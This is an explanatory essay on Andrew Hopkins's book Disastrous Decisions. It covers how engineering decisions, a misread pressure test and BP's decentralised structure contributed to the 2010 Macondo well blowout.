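# Andrew Hopkins's Disastrous Decisions: an organisational explanation of the Deepwater Horizon accident

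## The Macondo blowout and Hopkins's way of explaining it

*Disastrous Decisions* (2012), by the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, examines the accident that destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The rig had just finished drilling an oil well named Macondo for the British company BP. That evening the well had a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas, and the gas exploded. Eleven people died, and oil ran into the sea for 87 days. Hopkins traces the accident to decisions by engineers and rig workers, and explains those decisions mainly by how BP organised and rewarded its staff. A Portuguese translation, *Decisões desastrosas*, was published in 2022.

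Hopkins is an emeritus professor of sociology at the Australian National University. His earlier books cover an explosion at an Esso gas plant at Longford, a disaster at the Moura mine and the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. He advised the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, on the Texas City explosion. James Reason, the psychologist whose model of accidents he borrows, once told him half in jest that he had never got beyond his origins in sociology. Hopkins agrees, and he wants to know how organisations shape what the people inside them think and do.

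The official inquiries into Macondo established in great detail what people did, but most gave much less attention to why. Hopkins asks why the decisions made sense to the people who made them. They thought they were doing the right thing, and unless we know why they thought so, they or others will make the same errors again. He adds that people in such a position are often not aware of making a decision at all, because their understanding of the situation already determines what they do next. He therefore uses testimony and documents from the inquiries to reconstruct that understanding, then looks for what encouraged it.

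Hopkins's method has little evidence to draw on at a critical point, because the drillers who were watching the well in its last hour all died. He concedes in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout* (2011), a working paper for the CSB, that there is "almost no information about what they did or didn't see". He infers their state of mind from the survivors' testimony and from what the crew did.

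### The well, the companies and the day

The Deepwater Horizon floated in about 5,000 feet (1.5 km) of water, and the well ran some 13,000 feet (4 km) further into the rock. Oil and gas at that depth are under great pressure. During drilling, a column of heavy fluid, which the industry calls mud, holds them back. At Macondo the mud was more than one and a half times as dense as seawater. If the column is too light, oil and gas enter the well. Drillers call this a kick, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. A wide pipe, the riser, connects the rig to the seabed, where the blowout preventer sits on top of the well. The preventer is a stack of valves as tall as a five-storey building, with shears that can cut the drill pipe and close the well in an emergency.

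BP planned to plug the Macondo well temporarily and come back later to prepare it for production, according to the National Academies. A rig that has finished a well takes its riser to the next job, and the crew must first replace the mud in the riser with seawater. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group, a research group based at Berkeley, says in its *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) that the crew at Macondo was replacing the upper 8,300 feet of mud. At some point in that operation, the column of fluid in the well becomes too light to hold back the oil and gas, and from then on the cement at the bottom has to do so.

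BP held the rights to the well and designed it. It leased the rig and its crew from Transocean, a drilling contractor. Locke and Reavis, in a business-school case, count 79 Transocean employees among the 126 people aboard. Halliburton, a service company, was responsible for the cementing, and its subsidiary Sperry Sun supplied the mudloggers, technicians who watch the instruments for signs that a well is flowing. Hopkins calls the accident "Macondo" because the name is neutral. The team on the well came from several companies, and calling the accident "the BP oil spill" or "Deepwater Horizon" would single out BP or Transocean.

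The crew finished pumping the cement early on 20 April, and at 5.45 am the team declared the job a success, although it had failed. At 11.00 am a helicopter took home contractors who had been standing by to run a cement bond log, a measurement inside the well that checks the quality of the cement. By about 8 pm the crew had carried out a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure in the well to see whether oil and gas would flow in. Oil and gas did flow in, but the men running the test concluded that the well had passed.

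Hopkins's working paper follows the last hour and a half almost minute by minute. At 8.02 the crew began pumping seawater into the riser. At about 8.52, by BP's estimate, the well began to flow. The plainest sign of this is that more fluid comes out than goes in, but the crew, in a hurry to finish, had made the comparison nearly impossible. Between 8.59 and 9.06 they emptied another tank into the pit that was receiving fluid from the well, and the mudlogger put the surplus down to that. Minutes later they redirected the outflow into the sea, past both the pit and the mudlogger's flow meter, which left him "effectively blind". At about 9.31 the drillers stopped the pumps, noticed odd pressure readings and started to look into them. Mud and gas came over the deck at 9.40. (The book has 9.45 and the Study Group 9.47; nothing in the argument depends on the difference.)

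The gas reached the engine room, and two explosions followed. Of the 126 people aboard, 115 escaped, some by jumping into the sea. The CSB, in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), counts 17 injured besides the 11 dead. The rig burned for two days and sank. The blowout preventer had not closed the well. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil had escaped by the time engineers stopped the flow, according to a speech by the head of BOEM, the federal offshore regulator. Two years later, BP still expected to pay more than $40 billion in compensation and fines.

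### Slices of cheese

Hopkins builds his explanation on the idea of a barrier, meaning any safeguard against an accident, including tests, procedures and training courses. Drillers usually use the word only for physical safeguards such as cement plugs, and their rule of thumb is to have at least two of these in place at all times. Defence in depth means relying on several barriers so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

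If two barriers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and are independent, both fail together 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and every further barrier cuts the risk again. But if people relax once they believe the first barrier has worked, the second may fail four times out of five when the first has failed without their noticing. The joint risk is then 8 per cent, only slightly lower than the 10 per cent risk with one barrier. Hopkins argues that this happened at Macondo, where people neglected one barrier after another because they trusted some other one. He compares the result to a row of dominoes.

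| Barrier | How it failed | What people were counting on |
|---|---|---|
| Cement at the bottom of the well | It did not seal off the oil and gas | The later pressure test and, in the last resort, the blowout preventer |
| Negative pressure test | The testers took a failure for a pass | The cement |
| Monitoring of the well | The crew sent the outflow where nobody could measure it | The cement and the test |
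| Blowout preventer | Its shears did not cut through the drill pipe | An alert crew that would use it early |
| Diverter, which can send a blowout overboard | The crew sent the flow into a small separator instead, and gas spread over the deck | All the earlier barriers |
| Control of ignition | Gas entered the engine room, probably meeting a spark there | All the earlier barriers |
| Plan for stopping the flow | BP had only the option of a relief well, which takes many weeks | The oil spill response plan |
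| Oil spill response plan | It did not keep the oil off the coast | The barriers against a blowout |

The cement bond log is missing from the table because BP never meant it as an independent safeguard. The team was to use it only if something else suggested that the cement had failed.

People trusted the blowout preventer more than any other barrier, and Hopkins shows in the chapter *Efeito dominó* (2022) that it deserved little of that trust. A confidential study that Transocean commissioned in 2009 found eleven cases in which deepwater crews had lost control of a well and then activated the device. They regained control in six. Eleven cases is a small sample, but the design also gave reasons for doubt. The shears could not cut the thick joints between sections of drill pipe, which make up a tenth of the pipe's length. More important, the designers had assumed that a watchful crew would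 activate the device long before oil and gas reached the deck. At Macondo nobody activated it that early, and the pipe inside had already buckled when the shears closed on it. Hopkins points out that a crew that monitors its well properly will close it early, so the emergency function is needed mainly when a crew has failed to monitor the well, which is when it is least likely to work.

A single row of slices doesn't fit what happened after the blowout, because two separate disasters followed, an explosion and an oil spill, each with its own barriers. Hopkins therefore switches to a bow-tie diagram, with the blowout as the knot and several paths leading into and out of it. The later barriers could have made a large difference. A study by the regulator found that there was no explosion in 16 of 20 earlier blowouts where crews had sent the flow overboard. On the Deepwater Horizon, the standard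 valve setting sent the flow to the separator, which suits small flows and keeps mud out of the sea. The spill plan included protection for walruses, which don't live in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Causes without a culprit

On this view, the accident had no single cause. Each failure before the blowout was a cause, because the blowout would not have happened without it, but none was sufficient, because any other barrier would have stopped the sequence if it had held. BP, Transocean and Halliburton were each responsible for one or more of the failed barriers, so none of them can be said to have caused the accident alone. The model therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to assign blame, and Hopkins expects the lawyers in the litigation to have no use for it.

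An accident caused by a combination of failures can still be someone's fault. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, in its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), also describes the blowout as a combination of failures, but holds each company to account: BP for poor control of last-minute changes, Halliburton for weak supervision of its cementing staff, and Transocean for inadequate training in detecting kicks. Hopkins leaves such judgements aside. He concentrates on BP because he thinks some of the most useful lessons for prevention lie there, and he says this is not a verdict on its guilt.

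A more serious weakness of the model in its simple form is that it doesn't explain why barriers fail. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) used the same image of cheese slices but went no further than identifying the failed barriers, and critics widely attacked it for that. Hopkins uses a fuller version that Reason published in 1997. Reason placed three layers beneath the slices: the unsafe acts of individuals, the workplace conditions that led to those acts, and the organisational factors that produced the conditions. Causes run upwards from the organisation to the failed barrier, and the investigator traces them back down. The model also includes a path by which the organisation can weaken a barrier directly, without any front-line error. Hopkins gives the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents as examples, since nothing the crews did contributed to either.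 He would add government regulation as a further layer.

At the organisational level, Hopkins finds four main faults in BP: a misdirected bonus system, a decentralised structure, a poor grasp of defence in depth and a one-sided idea of safety. He explains the last of these in the chapter *O significado de segurança* (2022) by distinguishing personal safety from process safety, a distinction that became prominent after Texas City. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from injuries, such as those from a fall on a wet deck. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases that arise from the hazardous process itself, such as a gas leak that ignites in a refinery. In drilling, the most important such event is a blowout. Companies usually measure safety by counting injuries, but disasters are so rare that a badly run plant can go for years without one while showing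 an excellent injury rate. Hopkins remarks that no airline would take a low rate of staff injuries as evidence that its aircraft are safe.

Hopkins reverses the usual order of accident investigation by starting with the engineers. Investigators commonly start with errors at the front line and work outwards, as he did in his book on Texas City. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Latest Andrew Hopkins book focusses on engineering decisions* quotes his reason: "this book starts with the engineers, since it was their flawed decision-making" that set off the chain of failures. He does not systematically trace the causes up to BP's chief executive, partly because the public inquiries had found nothing new there and partly because he had examined that level after Texas City. Accident research had paid less attention to engineers in offices, and Macondo offered a rare chance to study them because the inquiries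 had revealed how they made their decisions. The inquiries also brought to light a decision tree that the engineers had drawn up for the cement job. It is hard to decipher, but Hopkins treats it as the best single guide to what they were thinking and what they left out.

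## How the engineers and the rig crew came to believe the well was sealed

To cement a well, a crew pumps wet cement down a steel pipe called the casing. The cement comes out at the bottom and rises into the gap between the casing and the rock, with mud ahead of it and behind it. Once it has set, oil and gas should have no way up, either inside the casing or around it.

BP's engineers had chosen a casing design that was cheaper and would make it easier to start production later. Hopkins explains in the chapter *Visão em túnel da engenharia* (2022) that this design would put the cement under very high pressure near the bottom of the well, where it might escape into the surrounding sandstone. To keep the pressure down, the team had to use little cement, pump it slowly and lighten it with nitrogen bubbles. Using a small amount left less margin for error, and foamed cement is relatively unstable.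 At the last minute the engineers considered a more expensive and more reliable design, but they kept the original. Hopkins thinks the cement would almost certainly have held with the other design.

### A purely commercial bet

The engineers knew that they were raising the odds of a bad cement job. One of them agreed in an email with a colleague's view of the risk and reward, and another wrote that the thing was done and would probably turn out fine. Hopkins thinks it is wrong to read these emails as proof that BP knowingly traded safety for money, though they were easy to read that way after the accident. "Risk" at BP usually meant commercial risk, and taking it was considered a virtue. The head of exploration and production had told a conference in 2007 that the company took big risks for matching rewards. If the cement at Macondo failed, the team expected to find out, punch holes in the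 casing and squeeze in more cement, as it had already done twice higher up the well. The engineers were weighing the millions of dollars a repair would cost against the millions they would save if the job succeeded, and they did not think anyone's safety was at stake.

The best evidence for this reading is the risk register that the team drew up in 2009. It was supposed to cover safety and the environment as well as schedule, production and cost. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the team had considered only how each risk might affect time and cost. At one inquiry, a witness was asked whether a cement bond log would have reduced the risk to people on the rig, and he said he didn't know.

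The bet was purely commercial only if somebody noticed a failure, because undetected bad cement brought the well closer to a blowout. Some experts told Hopkins that the engineers could reasonably count on later checks. He responds by citing a study by the regulator that named cementing problems among the main factors in blowouts in the Gulf between 1992 and 2006, which suggests that companies often miss these problems. Another oil company told him that it assumes its cement has failed and routinely runs a bond log. Dalzell's slides, *Commentary on the book by Andrew Hopkins*, add that nobody acknowledged that a major accident is also a commercial risk. Given what Macondo cost BP, the team judged even the commercial risk poorly.

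### Four ways to fail and one check

When the pumping ended, about as much fluid seemed to have come out of the well as had gone in. The industry calls this full returns, and it suggests that no cement has been lost into the rock. The team therefore declared the job a success. (The regulator later concluded that inaccurate sensors had misled the team and that returns had not been full. Hopkins sets this aside because he is interested in what the team inferred from the apparent full returns.) The engineers knew of three other ways the cement could fail.

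The foam could be unstable. If the nitrogen bubbles merge, the cement sets with pores or large holes in it. Several of Halliburton's trial mixtures had proved unstable, though BP's team didn't know this. One BP engineer had asked for the test results three weeks earlier, saying the team needed them to make the right decisions. The results had not arrived when the rig was ready, and the team went ahead without them.

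The cement could also overtake the mud in the gap around the casing and leave streaks of mud through which gas can later escape. This is called channelling, and it is most likely when the casing is off-centre, so crews fit the casing with devices called centralisers. Halliburton's computer model predicted severe gas flow with the six centralisers BP planned to use. The team found more, mistakenly decided they were the wrong type, and went back to six. It adjusted their positions but did not run the model again. The engineers justified ignoring channelling by arguing that full returns would rule it out, since the same model predicted that channelling would cause losses into the rock. But several people on the job had seen channelling with full returns, and some of the engineers distrusted the model on other matters. Hopkins concludes that they believed the model when it suited their plans.

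Finally, mud could mix with the cement on its way down and keep it from setting. The team discussed this risk at a planning meeting, and according to the engineering team leader, everyone left satisfied with the volume of cement.

Nobody looked for direct evidence on any of these three. A bond log might have provided some. It would have cost roughly $630,000 to $880,000, made up of $128,000 for the log and 12 to 18 hours of rig time at about $1 million a day. *The Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident, 12 years later* (Figueiredo, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) puts the time at 9 to 12 hours, which would lower the total to between $500,000 and $630,000. The Commission's chief counsel and Halliburton thought the log would have detected a breakdown of the foam, but BP thought this unlikely.

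The team had warnings before pumping the cement. A valve at the bottom of the casing should have opened at 500 to 700 psi (pounds per square inch). Nothing happened until the pressure reached about 3,140 psi, when something gave way. An engineer wrote that they still didn't know what they had blown. The mud then circulated at a suspiciously low pressure, which the team blamed on a broken gauge. The engineers later said they had felt able to continue because the cement would be tested afterwards.

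### Nobody's decision

The leader of BP's well team decided to skip the bond log after asking a meeting whether anyone saw a need for it and finding that no one did. Hopkins argues that no one feels responsible for a decision made this way, because everyone is, and that the outcome depends on who happens to be in the room. In an even more casual exchange printed by the National Commission, an engineer on the rig proposed replacing the mud with seawater down to 8,300 feet before setting a second cement plug, and asked, "Does anyone have issues with this?" One colleague answered, "Seems ok to me." The proposal was part of a plan that left the cement at the bottom as the only physical barrier in the well while the crew removed the mud.

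BP also had a formal procedure for approving changes. For the final well design, it required seven people: one to start the document, one to check it, three to review it and two to approve it. Some of the reviewers and approvers had helped to develop the proposal, so they were not independent. The document they signed named only one danger to the cement job, that cement could be lost into the rock. To prevent this, it prescribed pumping foamed cement slowly, but nobody assessed the new risks this created.

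The decision tree, attached to the same document, called for a bond log only as a last resort, after a complicated series of other steps. One of the people who approved it believed it called for a log whenever returns were less than full. This is stronger evidence than most of what Hopkins has about the engineers, because it rests on a document and doesn't require guessing anyone's state of mind.

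### The pressure that came back

Only the negative pressure test could show whether the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. It simulates the well's condition after the rig has left, when seawater has replaced the heavy mud.

The pressure under a column of fluid, in psi, is 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its height in feet. The National Commission gives the density of seawater as 8.6 pounds per gallon, so 5,000 feet of it exerts about 2,240 psi. The mud was more than one and a half times as dense (at least 12.9 pounds per gallon) but lighter than another fluid in the well that weighed 16 pounds per gallon. So 5,000 feet of mud exerted between 3,350 and 4,160 psi, and replacing it with seawater would reduce the pressure in the well by 1,100 to 1,900 psi. Hopkins rounds the mud's density to twice that of seawater, or 17.2 pounds per gallon, which is too high. The crew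 actually replaced the mud down to 8,367 feet, which makes the reduction about two-thirds larger.

The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe, pushed the mud up past the blowout preventer and closed a rubber seal around the pipe. The seal was meant to carry the weight of the mud above it, so that only the seawater would press on the well below. They then opened the top of the drill pipe to let the pressure out, closed it and watched the gauge. In a sealed well, the pressure falls to zero and stays there.

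| Time | What the crew did | What happened | What a sealed well would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5.00 pm | Opened the drill pipe, then closed it | Pressure fell only to 260 psi and rose again to 1,262 | Zero, and no rise |
| About 5.25 pm | Did the same after tightening the rubber seal, which had leaked | Pressure fell to zero, some 15 barrels came out, and pressure rose to 773 psi | Three to five barrels, then a steady zero |
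| About 5.50 pm | Let the pressure out through the kill line | Drill pipe pressure fell almost to zero and then rose to 1,400 psi | Zero, and no rise |
| 7.15 to 7.45 pm | Opened the kill line and watched it | The kill line stayed at zero and the drill pipe at 1,400 psi | Zero in both |

The 1,400 psi is about what the oil and gas would have produced with no cement in the well. A senior member of the Transocean crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud pressed on the flexible rubber seal and the seal passed the pressure on to the water below. According to BP's interview notes, he told the two BP men, "this happens all the time". Every expert the Commission's staff consulted said there is no such effect. Even if there were, the pressure could not have built up again once the crew had released it.

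One of the BP men then insisted on repeating the test on the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. BP's permit specified this line, so using it was legitimate. But the kill line and the drill pipe led into the same water-filled space, like two straws in one glass. The gauge on top of each should show the pressure in that space minus the weight of the water in the pipe. With seawater in both pipes, the readings must agree. A witness quoted in *Negative Test Protocols*, an appendix published by the offshore safety regulator BSEE, also testified to this. The group accepted a reading of zero on one gauge even though the other showed 1,400 psi, which meant that one pipe was blocked or held something other than seawater.

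The blockage may have come from the 16-pound fluid. The crew pumped 454 barrels of it, about twice the usual amount, to keep the mud and the seawater apart. BP mixed it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, because the company could then legally dump the material in the sea after use instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that the fluid might congeal in narrow spaces. The CSB thinks the fluid probably plugged the kill line, while the National Commission considers a closed valve or frozen gas possible too.

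### Four processes in one room

The official reports mostly blamed a lack of competence. Hopkins accepts that nobody in the group was competent to interpret the test, but in the chapter *Viés de confirmação* (2022) he gives four reasons why several men with many years of experience all made the same mistake.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to prefer information that fits what one already believes. BP's representatives on two other rigs said that they had never seen such a test fail, and at Macondo the engineers had just declared the cement a success. The men were running the test to confirm that the well was sealed. The engineers onshore seem to have thought the same way. Their decision tree shows the test as a box with only one arrow leading out, so it had no branch for a failed test. The first draft of the plan for 20 April left out the test, which was added after Transocean's senior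 manager on the rig asked for it. The National Commission agrees with Hopkins, and found that the group went on "proposing explanations until they convinced themselves that their assumption was correct".

Hopkins takes the idea of normalisation from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the Challenger accident showed how NASA came to regard partly failing rubber rings as normal. He applies it to warning signs, which people can dismiss once they have found a harmless explanation. Before four men drowned in an Australian coal mine, water seeped from the coal face because the miners were approaching a flooded old tunnel, but the sign was dismissed on the ground that the seam was naturally wet. At Macondo, the bladder effect was the harmless explanation for the pressure in the drill pipe.

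The group also had a faulty mental model of the system they were working on. Anyone who clearly pictured two pipes entering one space could not have accepted two different pressure readings. Hopkins links this to education. No one in the group had an engineering degree, and he doubts that men who had worked their way up from the rig floor could be expected to think about the test in abstract terms. This is his weakest argument. As the National Commission points out, the test consists of lowering the pressure and watching for a kick, and Transocean relied on the same men to recognise kicks during drilling. The engineers onshore had degrees, but their reasoning about the cement was no better.

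Groupthink occurs when members of a small group suppress or abandon their doubts to agree. The test ran across a change of shift, so two BP representatives were present, along with a BP trainee and three Transocean men. The decision was BP's, but Transocean's crew had worked together for years and had a culture in which teasing kept people in line. Both BP representatives were sceptical at first. Then one changed his mind, leaving the other as the only obstacle to agreement. He later told BP's investigators that the crew had found his continuing worry about the 1,400 psi pressure funny. The Commission faults the BP representatives for not exercising independent judgement. Hopkins answers that the social pressure made this virtually impossible.

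That goes further than the evidence. The account of the teasing comes from BP's notes of interviews with its own staff, Transocean disputes the BP witnesses' version, and the men who proposed the bladder theory are dead. The doubter acted on his doubts by demanding the test on the kill line. His colleague was still defending the bladder effect in an email after the blowout, reasoning that it must be real if such an experienced man had seen it so often. That sounds more like misplaced trust in an expert than giving in to group pressure.

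### From one barrier to the next

The engineers had dismissed the valve's odd behaviour because a test would follow, but nobody told the men running the test how much depended on it. One witness said that drillers at that stage of a job generally feel that the work is finished.

Hopkins shows in *Efeito dominó* that the crew had begun to neglect monitoring before the test was over. For several hours that afternoon they pumped mud straight to a supply ship to save time, bypassing the tanks where they could have measured it. The mudlogger on duty complained that she could not do her job, and nobody took notice. Senior managers from BP and Transocean were touring the rig then and raised no objection, which suggests the practice was ordinary. In a general assessment of blowouts in the Gulf in 2009, BP had rated the danger to people as "low", on the assumption that a crew watching its instruments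 would have time to evacuate.

Managers of hazardous plants with good safety records responded differently when they found a barrier missing. According to research by Jan Hayes that Hopkins cites, they either cut back production or put a temporary substitute in place, such as extra monitoring.

### Hindsight and other readings of the crew

Hopkins tries to see the evening as the crew saw it, yet he also calls the test results unmistakable. The engineer Howard Duhon, who reviewed the book favourably for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, remarks that many of the errors we can now identify are products of hindsight. The first result, at 5 pm, was ambiguous because the rubber seal was leaking, which could have explained the returning pressure. Once the crew had stopped the leak, it could not explain the next two rises, which had no harmless cause. The men could have known this at the time.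 They could also have worked out in advance what pressures and volumes to expect, as other BP representatives routinely did.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for the argument about consensus. Engineers presumably agree on decisions by email and approve one another's proposals on plenty of wells that never blow out. Hopkins doesn't compare Macondo with those wells, so his case can show how consensus let errors through but not how often it does.

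Specialists in human factors, the study of how people perform in technical systems, emphasise different factors. The CSB also finds evidence of confirmation bias, but it considers fatigue and distraction too, and examines the gap between how planners imagined the work and how the crew did it. *The deepwater horizon explosion* (Reader, 2013) analyses the crew's behaviour in terms of non-technical skills, which are social and cognitive skills, such as teamwork and decision-making, that companies can train and observe.

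Figueiredo and colleagues give the fullest alternative to Hopkins's explanation. They stress how little a crew can see of what happens in a well ("we work blind!", oil workers told them in interviews). In their account, the Transocean supervisor on the day shift thought something was wrong with the well, but his shift ended and his successor formed a different view. The successor was on the last night of a 14-day stint, about to leave the rig for a promotion, and the well was 43 days late. On this reading, the doubt was lost in the handover without anyone having to ridicule it. These details suggest that the successor was tired or hurried but don't prove it, and the researchers, like Hopkins, have to guess what he was thinking. The two accounts are compatible but point to different remedies, because better handovers and rest would do little against groupthink.

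### Would his remedies have worked?

Hopkins wants one person to make each important decision alone, after consulting others. He cites research in which groups decided no better than their most expert member would have done alone. But it is hard to identify that member. At Macondo, the man who seemed to know most about such tests was the one who proposed the bladder effect. BP's representative already had formal responsibility for the decision but lacked the knowledge to make it by himself, and Hopkins accepts that his remedy depends on the decision-maker having that knowledge.

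Hopkins therefore also wants qualified engineers on site. His model is the shift technical advisor, a role that US nuclear plants introduced after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The advisor was an engineer with no operating duties whose job was to make sense of anomalies. Some BP staff thought a clearer written procedure would have been enough. It might have helped, since the crew's instructions for the test were little more than an order to conduct it. But a procedure covers only the anomalies its writers foresaw, and an advisor with time to think might have asked why the pressures in two connected pipes differed.

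The third proposal is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against whatever the group intends to do. Hopkins acknowledges that the psychologist Gary Klein has argued, on the basis of research, that appointed devil's advocates make no positive difference. The groups in that research were arranging staff holidays, and they ignored the advocate. Hopkins replies that mistakes about holidays hardly matter, and that people would take more care over a catastrophic risk, if only for fear of blame. He offers no evidence for this, and Macondo counts against it, because the group there found a sincere doubter funny even though their own lives were at stake. Hopkins has a stronger example in an Australian coal mine, whose safety plan required an outside safety officer from the miners' union to join the group that assessed warning signs. On at least one occasion this stopped a decision that would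 have led to an underground explosion. Unlike a critic appointed from within the group, the officer did not depend on its goodwill. Duhon's simpler suggestion, which needs no extra person, is to assume that the well has failed until the test proves otherwise.

In April 2010 US regulators did not require a negative pressure test, and the industry had no standard way of doing one. New rules that October made the test compulsory for wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed. They also required a professional engineer to certify that a well had two independent, tested barriers. Hopkins welcomed the certification because the engineer would bear sole responsibility and would visit the rig too rarely to fall under the crew's influence. The federal well control rule of 2016 kept the test compulsory and required operators to submit their procedure and success criteria for approval beforehand. If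 pressure built up during the test, they had to investigate the cause immediately.

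## BP's decentralised organisation and the lessons of Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency releases that vented into the open air. Vapour from the liquid ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead had been in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 m) to the drum, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

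Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reports that BP's own audits had identified many of the problems at Texas City before the accident. Hopkins (2008), in *Failure to learn*, asked why BP had not acted on such warnings, and compared the accident with the Longford explosion of 1998. He put much of the blame on BP's structure and incentives. He also found that BP had confused personal safety with process safety, and that bad news tended not to reach leaders who could act on it. *Disastrous Decisions* repeats these points and adds that BP had begun to correct its structure by 2010 but had left the Macondo team until last.

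Hopkins defined a decentralised company in 2008 as one in which managers decide how a site will operate "at the site or local business level rather than at head office". At Texas City, head office wrote safety standards, but each site was responsible for meeting them. Engineers Ireland's *A system designed for disaster* explains that the refinery's process safety manager had no reporting line to the company's vice-president for health and safety. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, criticised BP for giving refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. Decentralisation can't fully explain Texas City, though. The previous owner, Amoco, had run the refinery under fairly central control, and the Chemical Safety Board traced part of the danger to Amoco's cost-cutting in the 1990s.

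### Who settles an argument about standards

Hopkins argues in the chapter *Estrutura organizacional* (2022) that when an engineer recommends the best available practice and the business unit manager prefers something cheaper but still defensible, the outcome depends on whom the engineer answers to.

| Structure | Whom the engineer answers to | Who settles the dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
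| Decentralised | The manager of the business unit | The same manager | BP in 2010 |
| Matrix | Both the unit's manager and a senior engineer | Unclear in theory, though Hopkins thinks it works in practice | Shell |
| Centralised | A senior engineer, in a line that runs up to the chief executive | Someone higher up, if necessary the chief executive | ExxonMobil |

BP's business units were responsible for their own commercial results. A unit manager who supervises an engineer also sets the targets that determine the engineer's bonus, and those targets will probably favour the unit's commercial goals. A separate engineering reporting line offers engineers better careers and more experienced mentors, but decisions take longer, and engineers may insist on higher specifications than the job needs.

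After Texas City, BP appointed specialists throughout the company, called engineering authorities, who could approve departures from its technical standards. Each had a secondary link to a more senior authority but answered mainly to a unit manager, whose commercial goals gave him a reason to want such departures. Hopkins points out in *Decisões desastrosas* that a manager can often argue truthfully that one departure adds hardly any risk. If approvals become routine, the risk rises without anyone noticing. Even the manager of drilling engineering in the Gulf answered to a commercial manager, and his pay depended partly on whether drilling met its cost-cutting targets. By contrast, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had recommended in 2003 that NASA create an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost, and with sole power to waive technical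 requirements.

The chapter argues much of this in the abstract, but *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, 2020) gives more direct evidence from fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at an unnamed oil company. Its engineering division wrote the technical standards, but business units could waive them. One standard required crews working on onshore wells to separate the gas and burn it in a flare. A unit that was short of flares asked its own team whether crews could release the gas into the air instead. The team agreed, provided someone monitored the gas level with a portable detector. Nobody consulted the experts who had written the standard, and the unit approved three such waivers in two months. On one job nobody monitored the gas, and a gas cloud caught fire and severely injured two operators.

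In another of their cases, two production facilities each lost the backup pump in a safety system. One brought in an expensive temporary replacement, while the other ran without a backup for almost two months until the regulator stopped it. Both belonged to the same decentralised company, so the case shows that decentralisation lets practice vary, but it doesn't show that decentralisation always makes practice worse. The researchers had no centralised company for comparison.

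### The last team to join

In the 1980s BP had a matrix structure much like Shell's. Consultants urged Shell to decentralise completely, but Shell refused because it thought full decentralisation suited less hazardous businesses. John Browne, who became head of exploration and production at BP in 1990, was more receptive to the idea. The operations BP acquired in the Gulf around 2000 had centralised engineering, but BP promptly divided the engineers among its business units to cut costs.

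BP reversed this in mid-2008. The reports on Texas City had called for stronger engineering, but Hopkins thinks the main motive was productivity, because BP had concluded that ExxonMobil was more productive because it was more centralised. The change left out the exploration group, which drilled where nobody had yet found oil and typically used only one rig, the Deepwater Horizon. The vice-president for drilling had tried to include the group, but it had its own floor in BP's Houston building and did not want to join the others. Because its productivity was good, he could not argue convincingly for forcing it to. Hopkins concludes that BP had put productivity before safety without realising it. His only source for this story is a private communication.

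The exploration engineers finally joined the new structure on 14 April 2010, six days before the blowout. Until then, their team leader had answered to the operations manager for exploration wells. He now answered to the manager of drilling engineering, who almost immediately asked for the decision tree on the cement bond log. The team leader, new to the post, pressed the head of the well team to take seriously the computer model that predicted trouble with the cement. The head of the well team went along with both requests but complained to his boss that the engineering leaders' paranoia was causing chaos. He added that this was not Thunder Horse, the giant BP platform that had nearly capsized in 2005 because of engineering failures.

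The National Commission's chief counsel emphasised the confusion that the reorganisation caused. Hopkins objects that the chief counsel never explicitly claimed that it contributed to the accident, and finds no evidence that it did. He sees the reorganisation as a remedy that came too late. But the new engineering leaders' interventions had little effect in the six days before the blowout. The bond log remained a last resort, and the extra centralisers were not used. Six days is too short a trial to count against centralisation, but it also gives Hopkins no evidence that an earlier change would have prevented the blowout.

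Hopkins also argues that anyone asked in early April which BP drilling team in the Gulf would have a disastrous blowout might well have picked the exploration team, because its engineering controls were the weakest. He acknowledges that exploration is also the more uncertain kind of drilling. A single accident in one team isn't enough to show whether the weak controls or the uncertainty of exploration drilling explains the blowout.

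After the accident BP went much further, abolishing the post of head of exploration and production and creating three worldwide divisions, for exploration, development and production, whose heads answered directly to the chief executive. A single wells organisation was to make drilling standards uniform. BP also announced a Safety and Operational Risk division with power to intervene in technical work anywhere in the company. It was to have about 900 staff, and those working inside business units would answer to the division's vice-presidents. The safety function BP had created after Texas City had no staff in the business units, and its head did not report to the chief executive, who complained that too many people were checking the checkers.

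Hopkins suggests in *Conclusão* (2022) that BP's move towards central control shows it saw its structure as a major cause. That is possible, but a company in such trouble had other reasons to make a visible change. His account ends in 2011, while BP was still setting up the new division, so it shows what BP intended but not how well the arrangement worked or whether it lasted.

### Lessons sent but not received

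BP learned some things from Texas City. It moved people away from areas where explosions were likely and replaced the open vents with flares. But it left its decentralised structure and its bonuses largely intact until the Macondo blowout nearly ruined the company. Hopkins says an organisation has learned from an accident when it changes its structure, procedures, spending or performance measures, because such changes can survive the departure of everyone who remembers the accident. These changes depend on the people at the top, so he thinks the accident has to make an impression on those people first.

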